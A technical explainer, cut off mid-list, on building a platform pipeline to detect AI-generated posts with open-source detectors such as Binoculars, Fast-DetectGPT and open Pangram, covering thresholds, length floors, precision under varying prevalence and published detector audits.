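# Detecting AI-generated text on a platform with an open-source detector and platform-specific heuristics

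## The task, the pipeline and the error rates

AI-text detection means judging from a piece of writing whether a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) produced it. Forums and review sites use it to enforce their rules about AI writing, and researchers use it to estimate how much of a site's text now comes from machines. A cheap way to do either is to combine an open-source detector, a scoring program that anyone can download and run, with heuristics, which are hand-written rules that fit the site, such as a minimum length or a search for formatting that chatbots tend to leave behind. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), a survey of machine-written websites, puts the cost of a commercial detector at over 300 times that of the open-source one it used, although the commercial detector would have caught text from the newest models that the open-source one missed.

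The Reddit forum r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds, requires at least 500 characters in a post. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2023), based on interviews with 15 Reddit moderators, includes one moderator's account of a poster who was accused of using AI, pointed to that requirement and wrote, "so I just asked ChatGPT to do it". Most posters don't confess, so the operator of a detection system has to use about ninety words of text, an account name and a time stamp to decide whether a language model wrote the post.

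### From a post to a verdict

The program first strips out links, quoted replies, signatures and page elements such as menus and footers, because detectors are designed for continuous prose. He and Govindan used a tool that extracts the main text of a web page, but they found disclaimer footers left in the text of some human-written sites that their system had wrongly flagged. Epoch AI, a research group that tested three commercial detectors in 2026, also removed titles and headings, because a detector might have reacted to the format instead of the prose. The operator should still keep the original post, since some heuristics rely on the marks that cleaning removes.

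The next setting is the length floor, the minimum length a text must have for the program to score it. He and Govindan cite a test in which Binoculars, a widely used open-source detector, missed 4% of machine texts at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 20% at 128. Two Reddit studies set quite different floors. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) scored texts of 200 characters or more, while *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) required at least 250 tokens. The ninety-word post meets the first minimum but not the second. The program should label a post below the floor "not scored" rather than "human".

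A post that meets the minimum goes to the detector, which returns a score. Some detectors base the score on how predictable the words are to a language model, while others learn to score text from labelled examples. The program then applies the heuristics to the original post and the site's data on the account, looking for signs such as leftover chatbot markup or three long answers within ten minutes. A stated rule combines the results. For example, it might flag every post whose score passes a threshold, and also those that fall just short but contain the markup. A flag means only that the system has returned the verdict "AI-generated", which may be wrong.

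Filtering pages before classifying them can greatly reduce errors. He and Govindan judged whole websites, pooling 15 pages from each, and measured their error rates as they added filters. With every English page included, their system mislabelled 1.7% of human-written sites and missed 13.7% of machine-written ones. A 200-token minimum reduced these rates to 0.82% and 6.0%. Removing duplicated content and text that isn't prose reduced them further, to 0.12% and 1.5%. All these rates are pessimistic values, the 90th percentile over 30 trials. But only about a fifth of the pages in their recent web sample passed the filters, which is enough for a researcher but probably not for a forum that wants to moderate everything its users post.

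### Why a general detector is not enough

A platform adds its own rules because its posts differ from the text used to build and tune the detector, and because the detector receives only words. The mismatch can cause many more false flags. In *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026) took detectors tuned to flag 1% of human text in the original test data and ran them on Reddit and YouTube comments from 2019, when hardly anyone could have posted machine-written comments. The detectors flagged roughly 9% to 21% of them. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on web pages from before 2022. Their main detector, an open model from the detection company Pangram, was also set to a 1% error rate on benchmark text, but it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5%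 of pages that mixed English with another language. The false flags clustered within particular sites, so they suspected page templates. A site's operator can recognise a template and write a rule to remove it. The operator also has posting times, account histories and raw formatting, which the detector doesn't receive. Each rule needs testing because a badly chosen one adds errors.

### What counts as AI-generated

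Before counting a detector's errors, someone has to decide which texts it should flag. Much writing mixes human and machine work, because people ask a chatbot to fix their grammar, rewrite a paragraph, or draft something they then revise.

LessWrong, a discussion forum that automatically rejects posts scoring above a threshold, counts as machine output any text that a model wrote, even if a person edited it later, and any human text that a model substantially revised. It allows human text with light AI editing. One of the site's moderators put the boundary somewhere between changing scattered sentences and rewriting several sentences in a row. Researchers also disagree about edited text. Visokay and colleagues count a page as AI text if a model generated or edited it, but He and Govindan built 328 test sites in which a model had polished human writing, and treated any flag on those as a mistake.

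There is decent evidence that AI editing leaves its own traces. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi et al., 2025) showed that AI-edited text can be told apart from both human and fully generated text. *MixDetect* (2026) estimates how heavily a model edited each word. When its word-level results are combined to classify texts as human, edited or generated, it scores 0.916 out of 1 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the three classes. Editing also affects style differently from full generation. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared 14 features of style across about 45,000 human and generated texts and 273,000 edited ones. Generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human text and higher entropy, meaning that it spread its word use more evenly. Editing raised variety only slightly and lowered entropy. These features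 therefore separated edited text well from generated text but poorly from human text. Trained neural detectors were better at detecting whether a text had been edited at all.

The choice of detector can thus unintentionally determine what counts as AI-generated text. On essays and scientific texts that people had written together with a language model, Visokay and colleagues found that the open Pangram model flagged 94.2% and Binoculars 34.1%. The rate of false flags also depends on how in-between verdicts are counted. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that the commercial detector GPTZero rarely gave its "AI" label to essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. When "mixed" verdicts also counted as AI use and the required confidence was lowered, its rate of false flags rose tenfold.

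### The error rates

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, set out the standard definitions in a form that works for any detector. Each text gets a score, and a higher score means that the text is more likely to be AI-generated. The threshold is the score at which flagging starts. La Cava and colleagues, for instance, set theirs at 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four quantities then describe how the system performs:

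- The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the system flags.
- Sensitivity is the share of AI-generated texts that it flags. The remainder, the texts it misses, make up the false-negative rate.
- Prevalence is the true share of AI-generated texts in the collection.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are AI-generated.

Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate and usually sensitivity too. He and Govindan cite results for Binoculars on RAID, a large public benchmark, where lowering the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% raised the share of missed machine texts from 20% to 27%. Jabarian and Imas suggest that a decision-maker first choose the highest false-positive rate they can accept, then set each detector's threshold to stay within it, and then compare how much AI text each one catches. Some detectors fail this test. The Becker Friedman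 Institute's brief on their study, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), reports that an old open-source classifier trained on the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019, wrongly flagged about 30% to 78% of human text.

An operator looking at a flagged post wants to know the precision, and no detector's specification can supply it, because precision depends on how common AI text is on the site:

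precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)]

The top of the fraction is the share of all posts that the system flags correctly. The bottom adds the share that it flags by mistake. He and Govindan give an example with 5% prevalence, a 1% false-positive rate and a detector that never misses. Among 10,000 posts there are then 500 machine-written ones, all flagged, and 9,500 human ones, of which the system flags 95. That makes 595 flags with 95 of them wrong, or about one in six. The same detector looks very different on a site with less AI text, or more:

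| Prevalence | Correct flags per 10,000 posts | False flags | Precision | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 50% | about one in two |
| 5% | 500 | 95 | 84% | about one in six |
| 30% | 3,000 | 70 | 98% | about one in 44 |

The share of AI-generated text varies widely between platforms. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) estimated the share in October 2024 at about 2.5% on Reddit, 37% on the blogging site Medium and 39% on the question-and-answer site Quora. A Medium editor could therefore have good reason to trust a detector's flags much more than a Reddit moderator running the same software.

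The example's error rates are also optimistic. With the 4.5% false-positive rate that Visokay and colleagues measured on English-only pages, 46% of flags are wrong, even if prevalence stays at 5% and sensitivity at 100%. Lower sensitivity has a smaller effect. With a 1% false-positive rate and 72% sensitivity, close to what both of their detectors achieved on RAID, about one flag in five is wrong. Where AI text is rare, an operator who wants trustworthy flags gains more from reducing false positives than from catching more AI text.

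OpenAI launched its own detector in January 2023 and withdrew it on July 20 of that year because of its low accuracy. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reported that the detector caught 26% of AI-written text in a deliberately hard test set and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. If 5% of texts were AI-written, those rates would make about 87% of its flags false. OpenAI also called it very unreliable below 1,000 characters, twice the length of the Reddit post above. Commercial detectors have become much more accurate since then. Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words and found false-positive rates of 0% to 4% on text from before 2022. The detectors caught almost everything that a model wrote from a plain prompt, but missed 10% to 18% when the model had been told to imitate a particular author.

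### Judging a post and measuring a share

A moderator has to judge individual posts correctly, because even a detector that performs well on average can produce a false flag that leads to a deleted post or a public accusation. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing placed its winning story under review days after the award, because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. The writer denies using AI, and there was still no conclusive finding when Visokay and colleagues wrote about the case. They argue that any single flag supports a much narrower claim than one about authorship. The public demo of *EditLens* warns against using it for consequential judgments about real people. Forums still act on detector scores, and the EA Forum (2026) has begun to use them to label posts automatically. A high threshold makes sense for moderation because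 missing an AI post usually does less harm than wrongly removing a human one.

A researcher can estimate the share of machine-written posts without classifying every post correctly. On 10,000 posts, of which 500 are machine-written, the detector with the 4.5% false-positive rate flags about 930. A moderator can't tell which 430 or so of those were written by people, but a researcher who knows the error rate can subtract them as a group and get back to roughly 5%. Ibrahim and Zaki compared how the average detector score changed in Reddit's advice communities and in its hobby communities after ChatGPT appeared, so any bias that stayed constant over time cancelled out. They did not label any document as human or AI. Missed texts matter more when measuring a share than in moderation, because a researcher who ignores them will report too low a share.

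A changing error rate can distort measurements of how much text is AI-generated. Visokay and colleagues found that pages of 300 words or more grew from 49.1% to 54.3% of their web sample between 2019 and 2026. Detectors do better on longer text, so this change alone would have raised the share of AI pages they caught, even if the true share of AI pages in the sample had stayed the same.

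## How open-source detectors score a text

Open-source detectors work in one of two ways. Zero-shot detectors, such as Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, use an ordinary language model to measure how predictable a post's words are, so they don't need to be trained on examples of machine writing. Supervised classifiers, such as the open Pangram model, learn from thousands of texts labelled as human or AI. The two kinds tend to miss different texts. Binoculars does badly on text that a person and a chatbot wrote together, while classifiers can fail on language models and kinds of writing that were absent from their training data.

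### Perplexity

A language model reads a text in order and, at each point, gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose it has read "My dog" and the text continues "barks at strangers". The model might give "barks" a probability of 0.2, "at" 0.5 and "strangers" 0.1. (These numbers are invented, and real models work with tokens, which are often pieces of words.) The detector takes the negative logarithm of each probability, which gives 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30. Unlikely words get large values, so researchers call this value the word's surprise. The average surprise is the log-perplexity of the text:

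log-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σ log p(word | the words before it)

L is the number of words scored. The average in the example is 1.54, and perplexity is e raised to that power, or about 4.6. The model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely words each time. If the text says the dog barks at astronomers instead, and the model gives "astronomers" a probability of 0.0001, perplexity rises to about 46.

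Developers train language models to have low perplexity on human text, and the text the models produce usually has low perplexity too. The best evidence comes from *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from about 15,000 human documents, including Reddit posts, news articles and film reviews. Eleven language models wrote a counterpart to each document from its title. Varying the models' settings and disguising some of the results produced about 6.2 million texts. Measured with LLaMA 7B, the human documents had an average perplexity of 9.1, compared with 3.4 for ChatGPT's texts and 5.0 for GPT-4's. But the texts from MPT-30B, a model without chat training, averaged 14.0, so a detector that flagged only low perplexity would, on average, rate them as more human than the human documents.

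Perplexity also depends on the prompt, which the detector never receives. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A sentence containing both words is unsurprising given that request but looks very unlikely without it, so a simple perplexity detector classifies the answer as human writing. A forum has the same problem when a user posts a chatbot's answer to a strange request.

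### Fast-DetectGPT

Fast-DetectGPT compares each word in the text with the words that could have stood in its place. Ibrahim and Zaki, who ran it on Reddit posts using a small open language model called GPT-Neo-1.3B, give a formula that can be written as:

d = [Σ log p(xₜ) − Σ μₜ] ÷ √(Σ σₜ²)

The first sum adds up the log-probabilities of the words in the text. At each position t, μₜ is the average log-probability of all the words the model could have produced there, weighted by each word's probability, and σₜ² is the variance of those log-probabilities. The numerator is positive when the text's words are, overall, likelier than the average for their positions. Dividing by the square root of the summed variances makes a given difference count for less when the log-probabilities vary widely. A higher score means the text is more machine-like.

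Suppose the model always has three options for each word, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their average log-probability is −0.90. The most likely word has a log-probability of −0.51, so choosing it adds 0.39 to the top of the fraction, while choosing the least likely word takes away 1.40. A 100-word text that uses the most likely word every time scores 6.9. A 25-word text written the same way scores only 3.4, which is one reason short posts are hard to judge.

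Subtracting the average helps with odd prompts. In a passage about a capybara in an observatory, many different words could plausibly come next, so the average log-probability is also low, and an unlikely word lowers the score less than it would in a sentence about a dog.

### Binoculars

Binoculars makes a similar correction by division, and it uses two closely related models. Hans and colleagues chose Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version of the same model with further training to follow instructions. The score is a ratio:

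Binoculars score = log-perplexity ÷ log cross-perplexity

The top is the log-perplexity of the post under Falcon-7B-Instruct, calculated as in the dog example. The bottom measures how surprising the next word would have been, on average, if Falcon-7B had chosen it:

log cross-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σ over positions Σ over words v of q(v) × log p(v)

For each possible next word v, Falcon-7B gives the probability q(v) and Falcon-7B-Instruct gives p(v). The denominator uses the post's actual words only as context for the words that follow. Both models have to divide text into the same tokens because the formula compares their probabilities token by token.

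The ratio helps because strange subject matter raises both perplexity and cross-perplexity. GPT-4's answer to the capybara request had a perplexity of 2.20 (evidently on the log scale), well above the average for either human or machine text. Its Binoculars score was 0.73, which implies a log cross-perplexity of about 3.0. The words in the passage were unlikely, but less so than the words a sibling model would typically have produced in the same places. Binoculars flags text that scores below a threshold. Hans and colleagues used 0.901, so it correctly flagged this passage. Human text averages about 1, and random strings of tokens about 1.35. An operator combining Binoculars with other detectors has to reverse its sign first, since most of the others give machine text higher scores.

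Both formulas can miss text from a model that picks its words at random, in proportion to its own probabilities. Such words are on average exactly as surprising as the model's predictions imply. A text that Falcon-7B wrote this way would have a Binoculars score near 1, among the human texts, and for a text from GPT-Neo the top of the Fast-DetectGPT fraction would average zero. The two detectors therefore work only when a model favours likely words more strongly than random sampling would. Chat models usually do, but models without chat training often don't. Dugan and colleagues found that Binoculars, with thresholds set to flag 5% of human text, caught 92% of the texts from the chat version of Mistral 7B but only 62% from the base version.

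The settings used to generate a text can make it much harder to detect. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of words that the text has already used, which pushes the model towards less likely ones. On news articles, Binoculars detected every text that GPT-4 wrote by always choosing the most likely word, but only 0.1% of those that Mistral wrote with random sampling and a repetition penalty. Most people who paste chatbot output into a forum probably don't change the settings, so the problem matters more for detecting spammers who run their own models.

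Replacing words also makes machine text harder to detect. When Dugan and colleagues swapped some words for close synonyms, the share of machine text that Binoculars caught fell from 79.6% to 43.5%. Swapping ordinary letters for look-alikes from other alphabets reduced it to 37.7%, though a platform can check for those characters with a simple rule.

Zero-shot detectors can also flag famous passages written by humans, because these passages appear so often in training data that language models predict them almost word for word. The US Constitution scored 0.76 on Binoculars, and Hans and colleagues found that 3 of the 11 famous texts they tested fell on the machine side of the threshold. A forum whose members quote scripture or song lyrics should remove the quotations before scoring a post.

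Binoculars also does poorly outside English. In languages such as Bulgarian and Urdu, it rarely flagged human text but missed much of the machine text. Hans and colleagues blamed the Falcon models' weakness in those languages and expected a stronger multilingual pair to do better. Visokay and colleagues later tried a pair of Qwen2.5-7B models, which raised the share of non-English machine text that Binoculars caught from 15.1% to 27.6%. But the Qwen version had an AUROC of only 0.702 on English text, and they dropped the pair. AUROC is the chance that a random AI text gets a more machine-like score than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

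### Supervised classifiers

A supervised classifier starts as a general language model. Its developer then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on texts labeled as human or AI. The model converts each text into a list of numbers, and an extra final layer turns those numbers into a score for each label. When the score doesn't match the label, the training program adjusts the model's internal weights slightly to reduce the error. After many examples, the developer stops adjusting the weights, and the detector can score each new post in one pass. The detector can pick up patterns that perplexity doesn't measure, but nobody writes those patterns down, so a moderator usually can't find out why it flagged a particular post.

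OpenAI made the best-known early open-source detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a general model, on the output of GPT-2. Anyone can still download this detector, which is separate from the classifier that OpenAI launched and withdrew in 2023. It works well on GPT-2's output but badly on other models' output. On RAID's Reddit posts, it caught 99% of the texts by GPT-2, 44% by ChatGPT and 25% by GPT-4.

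The kind of writing can affect detection just as much. RADAR, another open classifier, detected 99.9% of ChatGPT's news articles in RAID but only 0.4% of its film reviews. A review site that chose RADAR based on the news result alone would have a detector that hardly worked on its reviews.

The open Pangram model is a newer classifier that its developers released with *EditLens*. They trained it on human texts and on versions that four language models, including GPT-4.1 and one from Meta's Llama family, had generated or edited. For English, it therefore labels text as human, AI-edited or AI-generated. The model is an adapter, a small set of weights added to Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The developers also released a smaller version based on RoBERTa. Visokay and colleagues dropped it because the Llama version matched or beat it on every benchmark outside its training data, and because the RoBERTa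 version caught only 0.5% of non-English AI text.

Desklib's open detector applies the same method to a model called DeBERTa and was trained on RAID. RAID's public leaderboard lists detectors trained on RAID separately, because a detector usually does better on texts like those it was trained on. For example, Visokay and colleagues calculated that open Pangram caught 89.9% of fully AI-generated English text when they included test texts from *EditLens*, the dataset it was trained on, but 72.5% when they excluded them. A high RAID score for Desklib's model is therefore weak evidence about how well it would work on a forum. OSM-Det, the detector used for the Reddit, Medium and Quora estimates in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, was trained partly on social media text. It should therefore suit a forum better, but a site would still need to test it on its own posts.

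A downloadable detector isn't necessarily licensed for commercial use. The detection code, the underlying language model and any adapter can each have a separate licence. Open Pangram needs Llama-3.2-3B, which Meta distributes under its own licence instead of a standard open-source one, so an operator has to check Meta's terms as well as Pangram's.

### Open Pangram and Binoculars compared

Visokay and colleagues ran open Pangram and the Falcon version of Binoculars on the same test texts. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human text in separate validation data, with one threshold for English and another for all other languages.

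| Measure | Open Pangram | Binoculars (Falcon) |
|---|---|---|
| AI texts caught, RAID | 72.0% | 72.7% |
| AUROC, RAID | 0.939 | 0.871 or lower |
| Human–AI co-written texts flagged | 94.2% | 34.1% |
| Non-English AI texts caught | 36.3% | 15.1% |
| Texts scored per second | 30.1 | 10.6 |

Open Pangram has a clearly higher AUROC on RAID than the other detector, but the two catch about the same amount of AI text at the strictest thresholds, which are the only ones a moderator uses. AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of all human posts. Hans and colleagues therefore argue that AUROC is a poor guide to choosing a detector, and they found that it often had no correlation with performance at false-positive rates below 1%.

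The two detectors differ much more on co-written text. The language model wrote a median of 77% of the words in the 258 co-written essays and scientific texts. Binoculars flagged fewer than half of the texts that were over three-quarters machine-written. Open Pangram erred the other way, flagging at least a quarter of the texts that were less than one-quarter machine-written. Open Pangram could therefore be too strict for a site that allows light AI editing, while a site that bans all AI help would miss most co-written posts if it used Binoculars.

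Neither detector is adequate for languages other than English. The non-English test texts came from models of about 2023, so they were probably easier to detect than current output. Pangram's commercial detector, Pangram 4, caught 70.8% of them, which shows that most were detectable.

Binoculars may also do worse on real web pages than on benchmarks. Visokay and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the flags from both detectors on millions of pages. For Binoculars, the estimated share of AI pages flagged was within a few percentage points of the estimated share of human pages flagged, so a flag was very weak evidence that a page was AI-generated. The estimate is indirect, because nobody knows which of those pages were AI-generated, but it is a good reason not to assume that the 72.7% from RAID will hold on a live site.

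Ibrahim and Zaki ran the test closest to a forum's needs. They took 300 Reddit posts from before ChatGPT and had four language models write a new post for each title. Fast-DetectGPT separated the human posts from the machine ones well, with an AUROC of 0.966 for GPT-4o and 0.875 for GLM-5.2, a model from 2026. Binoculars was about as good, at 0.896 to 0.967. They then repeated the test on comments, with the models replying to a real post. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.794 for GPT-4o but only 0.55 to 0.66 for the other three models, which is close to guessing. Binoculars scored 0.939 for GPT-4o and 0.850 for Claude Sonnet 4, but only 0.768 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.698 for GLM-5.2. Binoculars is therefore the better choice for a forum that wants to check comments as well as posts, but neither detector is reliable on comments from the newer models.

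### The Jabarian and Imas audit

Jabarian and Imas compared three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) with OpenAI's old RoBERTa detector. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. For each human passage, four language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote one of similar length and content. The table gives the range of AUROC across genres and models, the false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5, and the share of AI text that each detector missed when limited to flagging at most 1% of human text.

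| Detector | AUROC | Human text flagged at 0.5 | AI text missed with a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.998–1.000 | 0% | 0.05–0.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.960–1.000 | 0.7% | 0.2–2.9% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.984–1.000 | 0.1% | 0.4–13.7% |
| RoBERTa | 0.396–0.785 | 95.0% | over 99% |

The commercial detectors differed more after Jabarian and Imas ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a program that rewrites text to avoid detection. Pangram missed at most 5% of the rewritten passages in any genre, OriginalityAI missed at most 21%, and GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%.

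RoBERTa was useless in this audit. Its AUROC was below 0.5 on news articles and most of the résumés, so it tended to rate the human passages as more machine-like than the AI ones. With thresholds that flagged 5% of human text, it caught 59% of the machine text in RAID but only 2% to 3% in the audit. Newer language models probably explain part of the gap. The choice of human text may also explain some of it, because half of the audit's passages came from novels published before 2000, and some of these had no full stops.

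The only open-source detector Jabarian and Imas tested was RoBERTa, a classifier trained on GPT-2 output. Their data support the conclusion that such a classifier doesn't work on text from 2025 models, which is narrower than their own conclusion that commercial detectors outperform open-source ones. They did not test Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT or open Pangram. Dugan and colleagues included stronger open detectors in RAID, where Binoculars caught 79.6% of the machine text at a 5% false-positive rate. Of the four commercial detectors they tested, only Originality caught more, at 85.0%, while GPTZero caught 66.5%.

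Those results date from 2024, and the commercial detectors have improved since. Visokay and colleagues more recently compared open Pangram with the same company's Pangram 4. Their figures imply that Pangram 4 caught about 87% of the RAID texts, against 72% for the open model. It also flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from before 2022, while the open model flagged 1,593. Pangram gave the researchers free credits for its commercial detector, though they say the company had no part in their decisions. Commercial detectors seem to have a lead, mostly in avoiding false flags, but it is far smaller than the audit's gap between Pangram and RoBERTa.

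### Why default thresholds cannot be trusted

A threshold of 0.5 can be a poor choice for flagging AI text, even though a classifier's score looks like a probability. In the audit, RoBERTa flagged 95.0% of human passages at 0.5 and 89.9% at 0.9. The thresholds that best separated human from AI text ranged from 0.969 to 0.9997, depending on the genre. RoBERTa still flagged too much human text at those thresholds, so changing the threshold could not have made it usable.

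A bad threshold can also make a good detector look weak. At a threshold of 0.5, OriginalityAI missed 37% of the passages that Claude Opus 4 wrote. When Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each genre (0.003 for novels), the detector missed at most 4.4% of these passages in any genre and flagged at most 2.2% of human text. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because they chose and tested the thresholds on the same passages, but they show that the detector was already ranking the texts well. Pangram's best thresholds varied even more, from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels, so a site that hosts several kinds of writing may need more than one threshold.

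Some detectors can't meet a strict false-positive target at any useful threshold. GPTZero flagged 0.71% of human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. To keep the rate under 0.5%, Jabarian and Imas had to set the threshold so high that GPTZero flagged nothing. In RAID, Dugan and colleagues couldn't get the false-positive rate below 0.88% for Fast-DetectGPT or 16.9% for the commercial detector ZeroGPT.

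The 0.901 threshold for Binoculars has similar limits. Hans and colleagues set it for the Falcon pair on their own reference texts, so an operator who uses other models has to find a new one. Even a carefully chosen threshold can work less well on a different kind of text, as open Pangram's false flags on old web pages showed.

The operator therefore has to set the threshold using human posts from the site itself, and needs enough of them to measure the error rate they want. Jabarian and Imas also tried a false-positive limit of 0.01%, but a single false flag among their 1,992 human passages is a rate of 0.05%. A forum that accepts one false flag per 1,000 human posts would expect only five in a sample of 5,000, so even that sample gives only a rough check.

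## Minimum length and pooling of short posts

A threshold that suits a site's long posts can be wrong for its short ones. A score such as log-perplexity is an average over the words of a post, so it is noisier when the post is short. One unusual name can shift the score of a two-line comment much more than the score of a full page. If the surprise values of the words vary independently, the noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the post's length, so quadrupling the length halves the noise.

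Suppose, using invented numbers, that the average surprise per word is 2.8 in human posts and 2.2 in machine posts, with a standard deviation of 2 in both. The standard error of a post's average is then 2 divided by the square root of its word count. To flag only 1% of human posts, the operator must set the threshold 2.33 standard errors below the human average.

| Words in the post | Typical error | Threshold | AI posts caught |
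|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 1.87 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 2.33 | 75% |
| 400 | 0.10 | 2.57 | over 99.9% |

The AI posts are equally machine-like in every row, and only the noise changes. Using the score threshold for 100-word posts at every length would catch more of the 25-word AI posts, about 63%, but would also flag about 12% of 25-word human posts.

Fast-DetectGPT has the same problem in another form. Its scores for machine text rise with length, as the earlier example with 25 and 100 words showed, while the noise stays at about 1. The human Reddit posts that Ibrahim and Zaki scored had a standard deviation of 1.02, close to what the formula implies.

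Real posts don't follow the rule exactly. Neighbouring words are related, so 400 words contain less independent evidence than the table assumes. Some people also write plain, predictable English at any length. Longer text doesn't remove the error this causes, so the last row is too optimistic.

In tests on real text that He and Govindan cite, Binoculars' miss rate rose from 4% at 256 tokens (roughly 190 English words) to 20% at 128 tokens (roughly 95 words). The simple model behind the table predicts a similar jump, from 4% to about 29%, if the false-positive rate is 1%. Length isn't the only difficulty. Fast-DetectGPT's scores were lower for Ibrahim and Zaki's Reddit comments than for their posts. They had asked for shorter texts when generating the comments, but the square-root rule would explain only a small part of the drop.

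### The floors in use

Researchers have set quite different minimum lengths. The lowest are around 35 to 50 words. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026), which scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts with the open *EditLens* model, used a minimum in this range. The word counts in the table are approximate conversions for English.

| Study | Text | Floor | In words | Reason given |
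|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and Zaki | Reddit posts and comments | 200 characters | 35 | Detector unreliable on shorter text |
| Dutta and colleagues | Reddit and YouTube comments | Over 50 tokens | 40 | More false positives on shorter text |
| *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* | LinkedIn posts | 50 words | 50 | Too little text to score |
| Visokay and colleagues | Web pages | 500 characters | 90 | Excludes navigation, login and boilerplate pages |
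| He and Govindan | Web pages | 200 tokens | 150 | Binoculars less accurate on shorter text |

Four of the five floors are below 128 tokens, the length at which Binoculars missed a fifth of machine texts. Visokay and colleagues chose theirs to remove pages that aren't really prose, so it isn't evidence that 500 characters are enough for a detector. Dutta and colleagues tested detectors on tweets and similar short texts, and set their floor after seeing more false positives on them. But the floor didn't solve the problem, because the 2019 comments for which they reported high false-positive rates had passed it.

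Only He and Govindan describe testing a range of minimum lengths, from 50 to 400 tokens in steps of 50. No other minimum brought the false-positive rate below the 0.12% they already had at 200 tokens, and most raised it. But they were classifying whole websites, using 15 pages from each, so the result probably doesn't apply to single posts.

A platform can set its own minimum length by scoring old human posts and known machine posts in several length groups and finding the length at which error rates become tolerable. Setting a separate threshold for each group is safer than applying one threshold to every post above the minimum. Visokay and colleagues do something similar when they estimate the share of AI pages. They vary their correction for false positives with text length, although their correction for missed AI text varies only with the detector and the language. The program should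 measure length after cleaning, or a one-line reply with a long quotation will meet the minimum.

### How a floor changes what is measured

A minimum length also determines which posts a study covers. Ibrahim and Zaki compared posts from January 2021 to November 2022 with posts from January 2024 to November 2025. In informational communities, such as those for legal or medical questions, the share of posts with at least 200 characters of text rose from 0.54 to 0.75. In the hobby communities that served as controls, it doubled from 0.21 to 0.42. The scored posts in the later period were therefore a larger and differently selected share of all posts. Ten of the 90 hobby communities were left out of the analysis of posts because they had no post long enough to score in one of the periods. The share changed much less for comments, from 0.47 to 0.44 in informational communities and from 0.267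 to 0.272 in the controls.

The average detector score can change when the mix of post lengths changes, even if nobody starts using AI. To correct for this, Ibrahim and Zaki sorted the scored posts into length groups, averaged the scores within each group, and combined those averages, weighted by each group's share of the same community's posts in the earlier period.

Suppose 70% of a community's scored posts were short and 30% were long in the earlier period, but half were short and half were long in the later period. If the later short posts average −0.2 and the later long posts average 0.1, the plain average for the later period is −0.05. With the earlier weights, it is 0.7 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.1 = −0.11. Comparing −0.11 with the earlier average shows how scores changed among posts of similar length.

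In the real data, the correction made almost no difference. Informational communities' scores rose by 0.053 relative to the controls without it and by 0.055 with it. This suggests that changes in the mix of lengths among the scored posts explain little of the rise, but reweighting can't account for posts that were too short to score. Reweighting could also hide a real effect on another site. If people post longer texts because chatbots write them, holding the mix of lengths fixed removes part of the change the researcher is looking for.

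Raising the minimum length to 500 characters made a larger difference. The increase in scores went from 0.053 to 0.087, and the implied extra share of AI posts in informational communities went from 2.1–3.4 percentage points to 3.5–5.6. Ibrahim and Zaki note that the higher minimum selects a different population of posts. Longer posts may contain more AI text. The conversion from scores to shares may also give too low a share for short posts, because it assumes that AI posts on Reddit score like the generated samples, which were supposed to be 250 to 450 words long. By the square-root rule, a 40-word AI post would stand out only about a third as much as a 350-word sample. The data can't separate these explanations, so any reported share of AI posts should include the minimum length used.

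The loss can be much larger on the open web. He and Govindan began with about 1.3 million websites but could classify only 117,069 of them (9%), because a site needed 15 pages that passed all the filters. The minimum length removed more pages than any other filter. Of the pages they collected, 92% had English text, but only 32% had at least 200 tokens of it.

### Joining an author's posts

Instead of ignoring short posts, a platform can pool several by the same author. Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *Pilot*, describe a tool for customising feeds on Bluesky, a social network where most posts are too short for Binoculars, which needs at least 64 tokens. The tool labels authors by how machine-written their recent text appears, in four steps:

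1. The server gathers an author's recent posts, aiming for 900 characters, and skips authors with fewer than 280.
2. It sends the combined text, up to 4,000 characters, to Binoculars.
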